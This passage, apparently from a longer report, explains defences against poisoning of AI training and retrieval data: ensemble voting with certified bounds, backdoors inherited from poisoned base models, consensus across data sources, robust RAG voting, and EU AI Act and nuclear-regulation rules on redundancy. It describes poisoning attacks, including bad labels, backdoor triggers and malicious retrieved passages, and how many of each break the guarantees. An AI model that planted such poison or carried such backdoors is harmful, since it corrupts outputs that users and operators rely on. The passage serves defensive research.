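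Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 to refuse a refund. At worst, a poisoned example turns one "refuse" into "pass", which reduces the lead by two. After nine such changes, the vote is 26 to 24 and the refusal stands. A tenth makes it 25 to 25, and the result depends on the rule for ties. In general, the number of changes that a result is certain to survive is

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

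where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part. The 35 to 15 result would therefore be certain to survive nine added examples but only four altered ones if ties went to the runner-up.

The proof assumes that a single bad example can completely control the model that learns from it, so it holds however clever the attacker is. But each model learns from much less data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 50 models voting together were right about 70% of the time, and at least half of the test images had a correct answer guaranteed to survive nine changes to the training data. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee to five changes, because each model had become too inaccurate for the majority to win by much.

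The results were far better when the attacker could change only labels. Every model could then learn general features from all the images, and only the labels had to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 89%, and at least half of the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. This version would suit the refund company if it worried about corrupt reviewers but trusted the requests. It would not protect against an attacker who also wrote some of the requests.

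A corrupt reviewer's 90 bad labels could still exceed what the guarantee covers, because if they were spread at random over 50 parts, they would reach about 42 of them. If the company instead put all of a reviewer's labels into the same part, that reviewer could change at most one vote, however many labels were bad. The guarantee would then hold up to a certain number of corrupt reviewers, rather than a certain number of corrupt examples.

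The same method protects against backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger wouldn't work on models trained without the poisoned data.

### Language models and poisoned base models

Votes are harder to count when models write text, because they can word the same answer differently and each word affects the next. A harmful output matters more than a harmless change of wording, so *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) also calculates how many training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful output.

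One study split 50,000 examples of agents calling tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small language model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid tool call. The models together chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running them one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would bring the time back down but require far more hardware.

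Voting also helped against attacks larger than the guarantee covers. In another experiment, an attacker manipulated 10% of the data recording which answers people preferred. In the case where the attack worked best on a single model, it succeeded 49% of the time, but only 6% of the time when 20 models voted on each word.

All these voters started from a common base model, and the guarantee covers only the data used after that. If the base model has a backdoor, all 500 voters may inherit it and agree on the wrong answer. Later training does not reliably remove a backdoor, as Hu and colleagues found with their agents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a milder result for poison that made models prefer one answer over another. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in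 models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. To remove this dependence, a company would need to build voters on several base models, but those models might still have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

### When a whole source is bad

A supplier can corrupt every example it provides, and no limit on the number of bad examples would cover that case. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by keeping only what separate sources agree on.

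1. They fine-tune a separate "teacher" model on each source's data.
2. The teachers jointly write new training answers, one word at a time. In the simplest version, a word's score is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it.
3. They train a new model on those answers, so the company runs one model instead of several.

In one test, four teacher models learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. Narang and colleagues used a stricter version of the method, which keeps a change from the base model only if every teacher moved in the same direction. One teacher that hadn't learned the bad advice was therefore enough to suppress it, and the final model gave bad advice in at most 5% of 80 answers. It classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, up from 66% before training.

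But requiring every source to agree lets a single bad source remove something useful. When only three of four sources taught a harmless habit, ending each answer with a joke, the simplest version of this rule never produced the joke. The joke appeared in 104 of 128 answers when agreement from three sources was enough. In the medical test, the three-source rule allowed bad advice in one of 80 answers when one source was bad, and in 36 of 80 when three were.

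Narang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't make an answer correct and that one attacker can pose as several sources. In the medical test, teachers of the same kind learned from the same data and differed only in the random settings used in training. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would work with sources like the refund company's regional offices, which might all have learned the same bad habit from head office.

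### Voting on retrieved documents

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to documents that a model looks up. Its system, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately, so a malicious passage cannot affect the answers from other passages. For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. For free text, one version counts the keywords in the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from the common ones.

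Given 10 passages, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of the questions in one short-answer test when nobody attacked it. For 38% of the questions, it was guaranteed to be right whatever an attacker wrote in one added passage. The guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, a format more relevant to a judge model that can only pass or refuse. In tests with actual attacks, the attacker's success rate fell from over 90% in the worst cases to 15% or less. The guarantee dropped to zero when half the passages were malicious.

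Honest passages count in a vote only if they help to answer the question. A refund database might contain just one genuine rule about coffee machines, so one false rule would tie the vote. In Solanki and colleagues' experiment, a vote might have worked with one false rule among the three search results, but not with the average of 2.65 that appeared after they added five false rules. Reading rules separately also causes problems when one rule contains an exception to another, because no single answer takes both into account.

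Two later systems try to lose less information:

- Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also get a separate answer from each document, then find the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, they prefer the one with higher-ranked documents. The model then reads the whole group together. With GPT-4o-mini, this scored 80 out of 100 on writing biographies without an attack, compared with 61 for RobustRAG and 81 for a system with no defence. The main proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and that the software rarely misjudges a contradiction.
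- Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare combinations of documents by their embeddings and choose one close to most of the others. On one dataset with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. This avoids the many separate answers that make RobustRAG expensive.

Tan and colleagues' guarantee requires more than half of the combinations to be clean, so a few poisoned documents can be enough to break it. With 10 documents taken in pairs, two poisoned documents leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but three leave only 21, which is less than half. With groups of three, two poisoned documents are already too many.

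Shen and colleagues favor higher-ranked documents, which makes sense for web search because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation. This preference would be riskier for the refund rules if they were ranked only by similarity to the request, because a false rule could then rank first.

### What the law and nuclear regulators require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to hire people or assess their credit. It allows providers to achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. Systems that keep learning after release must also be designed to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions.

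The article doesn't say how independent the redundant parts must be, so two copies of one judge model could count as redundancy even though they would miss the same refunds. The refund system probably falls outside the high-risk category. The Act was originally due to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

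Engineering standards address independence mainly between organisations. Ghanem explains that IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, requires independent reviewers to be separate from the developers technically, managerially and financially. Two companies can meet all three conditions while using the same language model.

Nuclear regulators assume that redundant software may fail all at once. Under a 1993 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy, the designers of a digital safety system must analyse what would happen in each accident if a common-cause failure disabled the system. If a safety function would be lost, they must provide a different way to perform it, or another function that gives adequate protection, and show that the same cause is unlikely to disable the backup too. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that don't depend on the safety computers.

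A 1994 guide written for the commission lists six kinds of diversity, including different software, designers and signals. Different signals would have helped at Google's UK data centre, where both generator controllers read the same voltage sensors. The refund company could add a backup with a different function, such as a daily limit on total refunds, which the payment provider could enforce without having to recognise fraud.

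Such backups are expensive and add equipment that can fail or activate when it shouldn't. In 2023, the commission began letting designers use risk assessments to justify other protection or, in some cases, no diverse automatic backup. Nuclear engineers can base those assessments partly on decades of operating records, which the operators of AI agents do not yet have.
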